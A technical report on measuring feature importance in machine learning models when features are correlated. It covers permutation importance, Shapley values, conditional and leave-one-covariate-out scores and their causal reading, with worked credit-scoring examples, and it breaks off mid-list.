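# Feature importance when features are correlated: permutation, baselines and the causal interpretation

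## What an importance score measures

Feature importance methods assign a number to each input of a machine learning model, meant to measure how much that input matters. If a bank's credit model scores applicants using their income, age and housing, a feature importance method returns one number for each of those three inputs. Reviewers use these numbers to check a model, and scientists use them in the hope of learning about the process that produced the data.

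The model is a function f that takes the features X = (X1, …, Xn) and outputs f(X), a prediction of some outcome Y, such as whether the applicant repays. A loss L(Y, f(X)) measures how bad one prediction is, for instance by the squared difference between prediction and outcome. The model's risk is its average loss over the whole population, E[L(Y, f(X))]. Capital letters stand for quantities that vary from case to case, and a lowercase x stands for the feature values in one case.

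### Global scores and local attributions

A global score assigns each feature one number for the whole model, while a local attribution assigns each feature one number for a single prediction. For example, income can matter a great deal to a credit model over all applicants but very little to the refusal of one applicant whose income is close to average.

Global and local scores usually also differ in whether they use the true outcomes, Y. The best-known global scores measure error, so they need Y. Most local attributions leave Y out and divide up the model's output f(x), whether or not it is correct. An analyst can average the sizes of many local attributions into a global figure, but that figure still doesn't take Y into account, as Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*.

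A model can use features that do not improve its predictions. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, trained a standard boosted-tree model on 20 random features to predict a target unrelated to any of them. With little training data, the model overfitted and used the features anyway. Their SHAP values (a local method defined below) were clearly non-zero on average. Permutation importance, which measures the rise in error when one feature's column is shuffled, showed every feature to be irrelevant on fresh test data. Both results are correct, because the model used the features but predicted no better for it.

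### What to put in place of a missing input

We can measure how much a feature matters by removing it and seeing what changes. But a trained model is a function of all n inputs, and most models cannot run with one missing. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 existing methods, global and local, all simulate the removal of features in some way, and four of those ways matter most here.

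- Shuffle the feature's column across the data, so that each case gets the value that belongs to some other case.
- Set the feature to a fixed baseline, such as zero, the average, or a grey pixel in an image.
- Draw a new value from the feature's distribution given the other features of the same case.
- Retrain the model without the feature, which swaps the original model for a new one.

The choice between shuffling a feature and retraining without it affects the ranking even on well-behaved data. Ewald and colleagues fit an ordinary random forest to a public record of daily bike rentals, with 731 observations and 12 features. The model explains 90 percent of the variance on test data. They compute permutation importance, which shuffles, and leave-one-covariate-out importance (LOCO), which retrains. Temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the records began are among the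 top six features under both methods, but in a different order. The two methods also disagree about which feature matters most, and there is no obvious way to choose between them.

Covert and colleagues describe every method in their catalogue by three choices: how it removes features, which model behaviour it tracks (such as the output or the loss), and how it summarises the results, either as a number for each feature or as a single set of the most influential features. These choices can be combined freely, and the researchers built more than 60 new methods by doing so. Correlation between features causes problems mainly in the removal step.

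### Joint, marginal and conditional distributions

Take two features that are either 0 or 1. Let X1 be 1 for an applicant with a high income and X2 be 1 for an applicant who owns a home. Suppose the population looks like this:

| | Owns a home | Rents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Low income | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The four inner cells give the joint distribution, the probability of each combination of income and housing. The totals give the marginal distribution of income, which ignores housing. Half the applicants have a high income, and adding down the columns shows that half own a home. A conditional distribution is the distribution of one feature when the other is fixed. The probability of owning a home is 0.4/0.5, or 80 percent, among high earners and 20 percent among low earners.

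Suppose a method has to fill in housing for a high earner. She will be a homeowner half the time if the method draws from the marginal distribution, but 80 percent of the time if it draws from the distribution conditional on her income. If income and housing were independent, the two distributions would be the same, and many of the problems discussed in this report would not arise.

Drawing a feature from its marginal distribution produces less realistic cases as its correlation with other features gets stronger. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use the extreme case of two binary features that are always equal. If one of them is drawn from its marginal distribution, half the resulting cases are combinations that never occur. The model has not been trained on these off-data points.

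### The Shapley value

Removing one feature at a time runs into a further difficulty when features overlap or interact, because the effect of removing housing depends on whether income is still there. The usual remedy comes from cooperative game theory, the study of how members of a group might share what they produce together. Lloyd Shapley proposed his solution in 1953. Let N be the set of n players and let v(S) be the amount that a subset S of them can produce alone. The Shapley value of player i is

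φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the share of all joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second is what i adds on joining S. So the Shapley value is a player's average contribution over all joining orders.

With two players there are two orders, each with weight ½. Suppose the bank's model gives 40 points to a low earner who rents, 60 to a high earner who rents, 50 to a low earner who owns a home and 78 to a high earner who owns one. The applicant is a high earner with a home, and the baseline for comparison is the low earner who rents. Then v(∅) = 40, v({income}) = 60, v({housing}) = 50 and v({income, housing}) = 78. Income adds 20 points if it joins first and 28 if it joins second:

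φ(income) = ½ (60 − 40) + ½ (78 − 50) = 24

φ(housing) = ½ (50 − 40) + ½ (78 − 60) = 14

The 8 points that appear only when both features are present go half to each.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which applies this formula to models. The players are the features, and the value function v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. Since the model cannot run on S alone, computing v requires one of the replacements described above for the missing features, and the formula does not specify which.

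The two attributions in the example sum to 38, which is 78 − 40. This holds in general, and game theorists call it efficiency:

φ₁ + … + φₙ = v(N) − v(∅) = f(x) − the reference output

In some methods, the features' attributions sum to the difference between the model's output and a reference output, which is the output at the baseline or, if the comparison is with a population, the average output. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and other writers call it completeness. Lundberg and Lee also showed that Shapley values are the only attributions with this property that give an absent feature zero and never lower a feature's attribution when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much to every group of features.

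That uniqueness holds only once v is fixed. If we compare the same applicant with the population in the table, the baseline is the average score, 58.2. When housing is unknown and the method draws it from its marginal distribution, v({income}) is ½ × 60 + ½ × 78 = 69. If the method instead draws housing given the high income, v({income}) is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 78 = 74.4. The formula then gives 12.4 points to income and 7.4 to housing with marginal draws, and 10.9 and 8.9 with conditional draws. Both pairs sum to 19.8, as efficiency requires, so a correct total is no evidence that the split is the one the reader wanted. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, judge that the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution, which seems right.

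### Observing a value and setting it

People who read that housing contributed 14 points are likely to conclude that a house would help. That is a claim about an intervention, which has its own notation in causal statistics. Conditioning on X = x means looking at the cases in which X happens to equal x. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the expression do(X = x) for forcing X to equal x, which cuts it off from its usual causes.

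The two differ when something else, called a confounder, influences both X and Y. Suppose the table above is unchanged, but income affects both who owns a home and who repays, and 90 percent of high earners and 60 percent of low earners repay, whether they own or rent. Eighty percent of homeowners are high earners, so their repayment rate is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84 percent. The rate among renters is 66 percent, so the records show a gap of 18 points.

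Now let a lottery hand out the houses. Homeowners are then an ordinary mixture of high and low earners, and they repay at a rate of 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 60 = 75 percent. Renters repay at the same rate. With Z for the confounder, the two calculations are

P(Y | X = x) = Σ over z of P(Y | x, z) P(z | x)

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ over z of P(Y | x, z) P(z)

The second formula is valid here because income is the only confounder. The formulas differ only in how they weight the incomes. Observing uses their conditional distribution given housing, while intervening uses their marginal distribution. Janzing and colleagues based their account of feature importance on that resemblance.

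### Three questions behind one number

Cickovic and Serafino tested four popular importance methods, including SHAP and permutation importance, in *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog that gives their own views. With credit scoring in mind, they generated data sets of 50,000 rows and 50 features in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. They then fitted four kinds of model and compared each method's ranking of the features with the ranking by true weights. Over 500 repetitions with independent features, the rankings agreed almost perfectly. With correlated features, at a median correlation of only about 0.20, the typical rank agreement fell to between 0.3 and 0.8 (1 would be a perfect match), and in some runs it was negative.

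The result is a good reason to be cautious about reading a ranking as a list of what drives defaults. It is weaker evidence that the methods misdescribe the models, because the test compared the scores with the process that generated the data. A model trained on correlated features may weight them differently from that process, and a score that described the model accurately would then do worse in the test.

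It matters which question an importance score is meant to answer. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) separates the questions by defining, for each one, when a feature has no importance.

An importance score can measure how the output of the model f depends on a feature. A feature is irrelevant in this sense if some function of the other features gives the same output as f at every input, regardless of the data distribution. In the bank's model, housing is relevant because owning a home moves the score by 10 points for a low earner and 18 for a high earner.

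The information a feature carries about the outcome depends on the data distribution, not on the bank's particular f. It can be assessed for the feature alone or given the other features, and the two answers can differ. Housing alone separates repayment rates of 84 and 66 percent, but it adds nothing once income is known. A feature can also be uninformative alone but informative in combination with others. Ewald and colleagues give the example of two independent coin flips where Y is 1 exactly when they differ. Neither flip alone carries any information about Y, but together they determine it. Raskutti and colleagues add a definition based on risk, under which a feature is irrelevant if the best model of a given class achieves the same risk without it.

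A feature is causally irrelevant to the outcome in the world if P(Y | do(X = x)) is the same for every x. Housing is irrelevant in this sense because the probability of repayment is 75 percent whether we intervene to give applicants a house or to take it away. In this example nobody repays because of having a house, but the bank's model still awards at least 10 points for it.

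## Why shuffling a correlated feature misleads

### Breiman's procedure

The statistician Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001, in the same paper as the random forest, the model he designed it for. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. A decision tree divides the training cases into groups by a series of yes-or-no conditions, such as whether income exceeds some figure. For a new case, it predicts the average outcome of the training cases in the same group. The algorithm grows each tree on a random sample of the cases and considers only a few randomly chosen features at each split, so the trees differ.

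To score feature j:

1. Measure the model's error on a set of cases.
2. Shuffle the column for feature j, leaving the outcomes and the other features in place.
3. Run the same model on the altered cases, without retraining it, and measure the error again.
4. Subtract the first error from the second.

As a formula, with xᵢ for the features of case i and x′ᵢ for the same case after the shuffle:

VIⱼ = (1/N) Σ over i of [ L(yᵢ, f(x′ᵢ)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) ]

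Breiman's original version scores each tree separately on the training cases that its random sample left out (the "out-of-bag" cases), then averages the scores. For other models, analysts use the training data or test data. The procedure takes little compute, works with any model and has no settings to tune, which explains much of its popularity.

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) explain in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* that shuffling a feature breaks its association with the outcome, so the predictions should get worse if there was an association. But shuffling also breaks the feature's association with every other feature. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021) argue in *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* that this can make the importance score highly misleading. In their example, a model includes both sex and pregnancy, and after shuffling the pregnancy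 column it has to make predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

### The linear case

The argument needs some care, because there is a common kind of model for which the second break does no harm. Take a linear model, f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ, fitted by least squares. Let rᵢ = yᵢ − f(xᵢ) be its error on case i. Shuffling feature j changes the prediction only through the term βⱼxⱼ, so the error becomes rᵢ + βⱼ(xᵢⱼ − x′ᵢⱼ). Squaring this and subtracting the old squared error leaves

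2rᵢβⱼ(xᵢⱼ − x′ᵢⱼ) + βⱼ²(xᵢⱼ − x′ᵢⱼ)²

The first term averages to zero over the cases and the possible shuffles, because the errors of a least-squares fit sum to zero and have no correlation with any feature. In the second term, the average squared distance between a value and a randomly chosen value from the same column is twice the variance of the column. The expected score per case is therefore

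2βⱼ² Var(Xⱼ)

The factor of 2 comes from the randomness of the shuffled values. Replacing every value with the column's average would increase the mean squared error by βⱼ² Var(Xⱼ), and the scatter of the shuffled values around that average adds the same amount.

The correlations between features do not appear in this result. A feature spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so with a coefficient of 1 its score is 2/12, or about 0.167. Shuffling still produces impossible cases, but they do no damage because the fitted plane keeps the same slope outside the data, and if the true relationship is also linear, the predictions there are about as good as anywhere else.

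### A simulation with known coefficients

Hooker and colleagues used the linear result as a yardstick for more flexible models. They generated data from

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + noise

Each feature is uniform between 0 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The features are independent except for x₁ and x₂, which are the percentiles of two normally distributed variables with a correlation of 0.9 (a Gaussian copula). Each is still uniform on its own, but a high x₁ nearly always comes with a high x₂.

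By the formula above, the true function's importance scores would be 0.167 for each of x₁ to x₅, 0.24 for x₉ and 0.375 for x₁₀, whether or not x₁ and x₂ are correlated. The researchers trained three models on 2,000 observations: a random forest, a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 nodes, and a linear model. They then ranked the features by permutation importance, repeated this 50 times (10 according to one figure caption) and averaged the ranks.

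When all features were independent, all three kinds of model ranked them correctly. When x₁ and x₂ were correlated at 0.9, the linear models still ranked the features correctly, but the random forests and neural networks placed x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, which have the same coefficient, and often above x₉, which has a larger one. The finding for forests looks firmer than the one for networks, because Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues reran the simulation in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) and found inflated scores mainly in the forest.

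A correlation of 0.9 is high, so Hooker and colleagues also varied it, along with the sample size. They gave x₁ and x₂ coefficients of 0.8, which makes both less important than x₃ to x₅. In small samples, even a modest correlation raised x₁ and x₂ above those three, and the effect was strongest for Breiman's out-of-bag version. More data removed the problem when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong. In the strong case, the average rank of x₁ and x₂, counting up from the least important feature, never fell below 5, even with the largest sample of 5,000. The correct rank is 4, because x₆ and x₇ are the least important and x₁, x₂ and x₈ tie for the next three places.

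Altmann, in *PFI, LOCO and Correlated Features*, a chapter of an online textbook, ran a simpler test that supports the same conclusion. Four features had equal coefficients, and the correlation between two of them ranged from 0 to 0.99. Above 0.5, the correlated pair almost always had the two highest importance scores in the random forest. A support vector machine, another flexible model, showed the same pattern more weakly. The linear model's scores for the four features stayed close together throughout.

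### What happens in the empty corners

To find out why, Hooker and colleagues reduced the problem to two features. The outcome is y = x₁ + noise, so x₂ has no effect on y, but the copula again correlates x₂ with x₁ at 0.9. They trained forests on 200 such cases and repeated this 100 times.

If the cases are plotted in a square with x₁ on the horizontal axis and x₂ on the vertical, they lie in a band along the diagonal from bottom left to top right, and the other two corners are empty. Shuffling x₂ gives each case an x₂ value unrelated to its x₁, so the shuffled cases fill the whole square, including those two corners.

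For example, shuffling might move a case from (0.1, 0.1), where the outcome is about 0.1, to (0.1, 0.9), near the top-left corner. Since x₂ has no effect, the right prediction is still about 0.1. A decision tree divides the square into rectangles and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in each. No training cases lie near the top-left corner, so the rectangle that covers it must extend far enough to include some. In some trees, it extends down the left side and includes cases from the bottom left, so the prediction is about 0.1. In others, it extends along the top and includes cases from the top right, so the prediction is about 0.9. If a quarter of the trees predict 0.9 and the rest predict 0.1, the forest's average prediction is 0.3.

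A feature that does not affect the outcome has moved the forest's prediction from 0.1 to 0.3. The trees split on x₂ because, among real cases, it predicts the outcome nearly as well as x₁, and the random choice of features at each split often leaves x₁ out. Splitting on x₂ causes little error inside the band but large errors in the corners, where shuffling puts many cases.

For this example we can write down exactly what x₂'s score consists of. Let e(x) be the model's error, the gap between its prediction and x₁. Shuffling x₂ leaves x₁ alone, so on fresh data with squared loss the score of x₂ is

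E[e(X′)²] − E[e(X)²]

where X is a real case and X′ a shuffled one. All of it is extra error at the shuffled points.

Neural networks make different errors in the corners. Hooker and colleagues trained 100 networks on data of this kind and found that their predictions agreed near the data but diverged sharply with distance from it. They suspect that the networks behave somewhat like a high-degree polynomial, which can swing wildly outside the range of the points it was fitted to. Such errors can cancel out across many networks and still raise the average importance score, because the formula squares them. An analyst with a single network also gets a score that depends on that network's particular errors in the corners.

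This two-feature example doesn't fully explain the ten-feature simulation, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. In the simulation, x₁ and x₂ matter equally. Suppose y = x₁ + x₂ and the shuffle moves a case from (0.1, 0.1) to (0.9, 0.1), where the right prediction is 1.0. Some trees predict about 0.2 and others about 1.8. If half the trees give each value, the forest's average is right and the importance score isn't inflated.

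Hooker and colleagues find a second cause in the training. When x₁ and x₂ rise and fall together, their sum varies almost twice as much as it would if they were independent, so the pair accounts for more of the variation in the outcome and the trees use more of their splits on it. Breiman's out-of-bag version may add a third cause, because it scores the trees one by one. In the case above, where the outcome was 0.2 before the shuffle, a tree that gives 0.2 afterward adds no squared error and a tree that gives 1.8 adds 2.56. The average is 1.28, while the true function would add only 0.64. That would fit the finding that the out-of-bag scores were especially inflated in small samples.

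### The argument, and a defence of the score

Put as premises, the case against shuffling runs like this:

1. Shuffling a feature that is correlated with others creates off-data points, and more of them as the correlation gets stronger.
2. The output of a flexible model at such points depends heavily on quirks of the learning method, because no training data constrain it there.
3. The score averages the loss over all the shuffled points, including these.

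The score therefore mixes the model's reliance on the feature in real cases with its error on combinations of feature values that don't occur in real cases, and nobody can separate the two from the score alone.

The first premise is close to arithmetic, but how much it matters depends on the data. In the bank's table of income and housing, 20 percent of applicants are either high earners who rent or low earners who own. Shuffling raises that to 50 percent, but a reasonable sample would already contain plenty of both groups. Shuffling becomes a problem when the training data contains no such combinations. The second premise is an empirical claim about particular learning methods. It is well supported for random forests, less so for neural networks, and false for a linear model of a linear relationship.

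Someone auditing the model could accept all three premises and still defend the score. The forest does give 0.3 at (0.1, 0.9). Its function depends on x₂, and a score of zero would hide that. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, argue similarly that if a fitted function is poor, the fault lies with the function, and an importance score can at most describe that function accurately. They still want scores that avoid off-data points, so they don't conclude that shuffling is fine. They also note that a correlation in the training data can break later if somebody starts to control the features separately, and points in the corners can then occur. On this view, shuffling is an experiment on the model's inputs, an interpretation that Janzing and colleagues make precise in their causal account.

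Hooker and colleagues grant part of this. *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives*, an earlier preprint by Hooker and Mentch (2019), called the methods flawed with little qualification. The journal version distinguishes a "model audit", which takes the fitted model as given and summarises its behaviour, from statistical inference, which uses the model to learn about the relationship behind the data. Their own complaint concerns inference. They treat a fitted forest's score as an estimate of the score the true function would have, and this estimate is biased.

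The defence describes the score correctly but fails for most of the ways people use it. A bank that asks which features matter wants to know about its applicants, none of whom have the impossible combinations of features that shuffling creates. Scientists often use the scores to select features, by training a forest, dropping the lowest-scoring features and training again. In the ten-feature simulation, this procedure would keep both x₁ and x₂ and drop features with equal or larger coefficients, even though once one of the pair is in the model, the other adds little.

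Even as an audit of the model, the score is odd. It compares the model's output for a shuffled case with the outcome of the original case, because no outcome was observed for the shuffled one. It also weights points outside the data by how often shuffling produces them, which is unrelated to how often they will occur in use. An auditor worried about unusual inputs would do better to choose some and test the model on them directly.

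### Three faults that look alike

The common warning that permutation importance is unreliable with correlated features conflates at least three problems. These problems have different causes and can push a score in opposite directions.

Hooker and colleagues argue that extrapolation causes a large bias only when features are correlated and the model is flexible. It tends to raise the scores of the correlated features, but it's hard to tell how much of a given score it accounts for. *TRIP* (2025), which presents a statistical test for the problem, reports a simulation in which two correlated features had much higher permutation scores than conditional scores, while independent features had similar scores on both. Extrapolation may explain part of that gap, but it can't explain all of it, because a correlated feature has a low conditional score even under a linear model that is right everywhere.

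Shared credit arises when two features carry the same information, and it doesn't require the model to make any error. Altmann gives the example of a forest that predicts heart attacks from a person's weight yesterday. Add today's weight to the data, and some trees will split on one and some on the other, so the importance of weight divides between them. A linear model shows how arbitrary the division can be. Suppose a bank has recorded income twice, in two identical columns with a variance of 1, and the right coefficient for income is 1. The model can put the whole coefficient on one column, or half on each, or even 3 on one and −2 on the other:

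| Coefficients | Prediction for every real applicant | Permutation scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | the same | 2 and 0 |
| ½ and ½ | the same | ½ and ½ |
| 3 and −2 | the same | 18 and 8 |

The three models are indistinguishable on real data. Each pair of scores is accurate for its model, but the bank cannot learn from any of them how much income matters. Most fitting procedures avoid solutions like 3 and −2 when the columns are exact copies, but an ordinary regression can produce similar ones when the columns are nearly identical and the data is noisy.

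A feature can also gain credit in this way without any effect of its own. Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010), in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, simulated twelve features, four of them correlated with one another at 0.9. One of the four, x₄, had a coefficient of zero. Because it moved with the other three, its correlation with the outcome was about 0.79, compared with −0.36 for an uncorrelated feature with a coefficient of −5. Tree-building algorithms evaluate each candidate for the first split separately, so x₄ looked like a strong candidate, and it received a higher importance score than the uncorrelated features whose coefficients were also zero.

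That is mostly a result of how forests learn. When the algorithm could choose from eight features at each split, x₄ competed more often with the features it was standing in for, and the scores came closer to the true coefficients. When none of the twelve features had any relation to the outcome, correlation made almost no difference to the scores. Nicodemus and colleagues don't call the inflation a bias in every case. A geneticist looking for a disease-causing variant may welcome high scores for its neighbours on the chromosome, since they show where to look. Two years earlier, *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) had traced the advantage of correlated features in a forest's scores to both the way the trees choose their splits and the shuffling itself.

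A poor model is a problem whether or not features are correlated. Altmann warns that when a model predicts badly, its importance scores can change greatly from one run to the next. The 2007 paper by Strobl and colleagues is mainly about how a feature's number of categories affects its importance score, though later papers sometimes cite it for a bias towards correlated features. Its simulations used features that were independent of one another and, in one set of runs, of the outcome too. In those runs, the permutation scores averaged close to zero, as they should, but they varied most for the feature with the most categories (twenty). With only 120 cases, a single run could make a useless feature look important because it had many categories.

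A result on real data can involve more than one of these faults. Hooker and colleagues trained a random forest to predict the logarithm of hourly bike rentals from 14 features. They ranked the features by the out-of-bag permutation score, and again by the loss of accuracy when the model is retrained after shuffling a feature. Many features ranked similarly on both, but temperature ranked high on the out-of-bag score and quite low on the retrained one. A researcher who selected features by the out-of-bag score might have kept temperature and dropped the year, which could have harmed the later analysis.

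The paper presents this as an illustration of what is at stake in practice. It is a fair illustration, but it isn't clean evidence of extrapolation. Retraining lets the model get temperature's information from the season and the other features, so temperature would have lost importance on the second score even if the forest had been right at every shuffled point. The simulations are stronger evidence because nobody knows the true coefficients for bike rentals.

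### Partial dependence plots

Partial dependence plots, a popular way to draw the effect of a feature, have the same problem. The plot for feature j shows, for each value x, the average prediction when every case in the data has its value of j set to x:

PDⱼ(x) = (1/N) Σ over i of f(xᵢ with feature j set to x)

For a linear model, the partial dependence plot is a straight line with slope βⱼ, again regardless of correlation. For a flexible model, the average at x = 0.9 includes cases whose other feature values never occur with x near 0.9. Hooker and colleagues drew the curves for individual cases in the example where y = x₁ + noise. Each curve followed the true relationship fairly well where there were data but could be far from it elsewhere. The partial dependence plot averages these curves without showing which parts of them came from regions with no data.

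## Importance given the other features

The off-data points disappear if we draw each replacement value from the feature's distribution given the other features of the same case. In the bank's table, the share of unusual combinations then stays at 20 percent instead of rising to 50. Conditional importance is the rise in error that follows such a redraw:

CIⱼ = E[L(Y, f(X̃ⱼ, X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

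Here X₋ⱼ stands for all the features except j, and X̃ⱼ is drawn from P(Xⱼ | X₋ⱼ) without using the outcome. The model f stays fixed, as in Breiman's procedure.

### What each method costs

The analyst doesn't know P(Xⱼ | X₋ⱼ) and has to estimate it. Strobl and colleagues, who proposed conditional importance for random forests in 2008, used the forest itself. For each tree, they divided the cases into bins at the values where the tree splits on features correlated with j, and then shuffled column j only within each bin. Zhu and Apley point out that with many correlated features, the bins must be wide to hold enough cases, and shuffling within a wide bin can still produce off-data points.

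Newer software fits a separate model of the feature. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) describes an R package of the same name with several such models. One assumes the features follow a joint normal distribution, which is fast but only works for numerical features. Another estimates the distribution with a specialised random forest, which is slower but also handles categories such as housing status. If the model of the feature is wrong, the redrawn values will be wrong too.

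LOCO avoids modelling the feature by training a second predictive model, f₋ⱼ, without it:

LOCOⱼ = E[L(Y, f₋ⱼ(X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

Neither model has to make predictions for invented cases. But the analyst has to retrain once per feature, or several times if training is partly random, and the score compares two models, although the bank may only care about the one it uses. Choosing the learning algorithm's settings is also a problem. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, choose them once, with all features present, and reuse them for the reduced models to save computing time. They acknowledge that the reduced models might need different settings.

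Permute-and-relearn shuffles the feature's column and then trains a new model on the altered data. The shuffled column carries no information, so the result should be close to LOCO's, but the new model has as many inputs as the old one. The full title of the paper by Hooker and colleagues states the drawback of all these methods, which is that variable importance "requires at least one more model".

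### The variance left over

For a linear model, all three scores depend on the same quantity. We can write feature j as Xⱼ = m(X₋ⱼ) + δⱼ, where m(X₋ⱼ) is the part that the other features predict and δⱼ is the remainder. We assume for now that m is linear. As before, r is the error of the least-squares fit and is uncorrelated with every feature.

If we drop feature j and refit, the coefficients on the other features change to account for βⱼm(X₋ⱼ), which is a linear combination of those features. They cannot account for βⱼδⱼ, so the error becomes r + βⱼδⱼ and the mean squared error rises by βⱼ² Var(δⱼ). Permute-and-relearn gives the same result in a large sample because least squares assigns the shuffled column a coefficient close to zero.

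A conditional redraw of feature Xⱼ keeps m(X₋ⱼ), the part predicted from the other features, and replaces the remainder δⱼ with an independent draw δ′ⱼ. In a linear model with coefficient βⱼ, this changes the error from r to r + βⱼ(δⱼ − δ′ⱼ). If r is uncorrelated with δⱼ, the mean squared error rises by 2βⱼ² Var(δⱼ).

| Method | Score for feature j in a linear model |
|---|---|
| Shuffling | 2βⱼ² Var(Xⱼ) |
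| Conditional redraw | 2βⱼ² Var(δⱼ) |
| LOCO | βⱼ² Var(δⱼ) |
| Permute-and-relearn | βⱼ² Var(δⱼ) |

A similar result holds beyond linear models. If f is the best possible predictor under squared loss, LOCO equals the average variance of f(X) when the other features are held fixed, and conditional importance is twice that. The two methods then rank the features identically, though they can disagree when the model is imperfect.

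In the ten-feature simulation, x₁ has a coefficient of 1, a variance of 1/12 and a copula correlation of 0.9 with x₂, so we can work out its conditional score. To find how much of that variance x₂ predicts, imagine two cases with the same x₂ and separately drawn values of x₁. The covariance of those two values equals the variance of the best prediction. The underlying normal variables have a correlation of 0.9² = 0.81, and for a Gaussian copula with correlation c the covariance of the uniform values is arcsin(c/2)/2π. The conditional score is therefore

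2 × (1/12 − arcsin(0.405)/2π) ≈ 0.034

For x₁ in the same function, shuffling gives 0.167 and LOCO gives 0.017. The best prediction of x₁ from x₂ is slightly curved, but a straight line leaves almost exactly the same variance unexplained. The conditional score ranks x₁ below x₇, which scores 0.042 with half the coefficient of x₁. Only x₆, whose coefficient is zero, scores lower than x₁ and x₂.

### Exact copies

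The difference is most extreme when two columns are identical, as with the bank that has recorded income twice. Each column determines the other, so redrawing one given the other returns the same value, and the conditional score is zero. LOCO is also zero, because a model refitted without one copy can still use the other. An analyst who deleted every feature with a score of zero would therefore delete income altogether, even though it may be the bank's most useful feature.

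One remedy is to treat the copies as a group. Burk and colleagues' package can leave out, shuffle or redraw several features together. The three linear models of the last section, with coefficients of 1 and 0, ½ and ½, and 3 and −2, had very different shuffling scores for each column. If we shuffle both columns with the same permutation, the pair scores 2 in all three models, because the coefficients sum to 1 in each. Leaving out the pair and retraining gives a score of 1. Grouping recovers the importance of income and removes the arbitrary split. But the analyst has to choose the groups, which is harder when a dozen features partially overlap than when two are identical.

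*Relative Feature Importance* (König, Molnar and colleagues, 2020) lets the analyst choose a set G of variables and redraw feature j from P(Xⱼ | X_G). The result is permutation importance if G is empty and conditional importance if G contains all the other features. G can also include variables that the model never received. The paper proves that adding a variable to G can change the score only if feature j depends on that variable given the rest of G. So if a column's score is positive with G empty and falls to zero once its copy is in G, the analyst can attribute that score to information the column shares with its copy.

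Their first simulation imitates an audit for indirect discrimination. X₁, which could be a protected attribute such as age or sex, influences X₂ and X₄, and X₂ influences X₃. The outcome is X₃ plus X₄ plus noise. They fitted a linear model to 90% of 100,000 cases and kept the rest for testing. The model gave X₁ and X₂ coefficients of almost zero, so neither had any permutation importance. But the scores of X₃ and X₄ were lower when measured relative to X₁. With the simulation's coefficients and noise levels, the linear formula gives X₃ a score of about 4.2 when it is shuffled and 2.2 when it is redrawn given X₁. Much of X₃'s importance is therefore connected with X₁, which the model does not use directly.

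Suppose X₂ is a legitimate reason for a decision. The auditor can start with X₂ in G and then add X₁. Adding X₁ left X₃'s score unchanged but reduced X₄'s, so X₁ is connected with the prediction through X₄ in a way that X₂ doesn't account for. Neither permutation nor conditional importance could have separated the two routes.

However, relative importance does not fix the score of an exact copy. If G leaves out the other copy, the redraw breaks the link between them and produces off-data points again. König and colleagues accept this drawback in order to learn more about the model's behaviour, which they consider useful for safety.

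### What a zero means

If the replacements come from the right distribution, a positive conditional score means that the feature carries information about the outcome given the other features, and that the model's output changes over the values that the redraw can produce. König and colleagues prove that the score is zero when either condition fails.

A score of zero is harder to interpret, because the model may have failed to learn a relationship that exists in the data, or the loss may be insensitive to that relationship. Under squared loss, for instance, a feature that affects only the spread of outcomes, and not their average, scores zero even with a perfect model of the average. To infer that a feature adds no information, we have to assume that the model is close to the best possible predictor, that the loss is sensitive to the kind of information the feature might add, and that the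 replacement distribution is correct.

Even then, the conclusion depends on which features are in the data set. Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial (2026) note in *Semi-knockoffs* the standard assumption that no feature is an exact function of the others. Under this assumption, a unique set of features carries information beyond the rest. Exact copies violate it because either copy can replace the other, so neither is necessary.

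In an example from Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, Z and W are independent standard normal variables, the outcome is their product plus noise, and Q is a proxy for Z with correlation ρ. The best achievable LOCO scores are 1 − ρ² for Z, 1 for W and 0 for Q. With ρ = 0.9, Z scores only 0.19, although Z and W play identical roles in producing the outcome. The difference is entirely due to Q, which can stand in for Z. If Z were missing from the data, Q would score 0.81 instead of 0.

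They recommend this kind of importance for deciding whether to collect another measurement, which seems the right use. A hospital that already has Z and W would gain nothing by paying for Q.

### Shuffling residuals

A simpler way to redraw a feature is to predict it from the others and shuffle only the prediction errors. But for a feature that runs from 0 to 1, adding an error of 0.1 to a prediction of 0.95 gives 1.05, an impossible value. The algorithm that Borgonovo and colleagues propose avoids this by working with percentiles:

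1. Convert every feature to normal scores, so that a value at the 90th percentile of its column becomes 1.28, the 90th percentile of a standard normal distribution.
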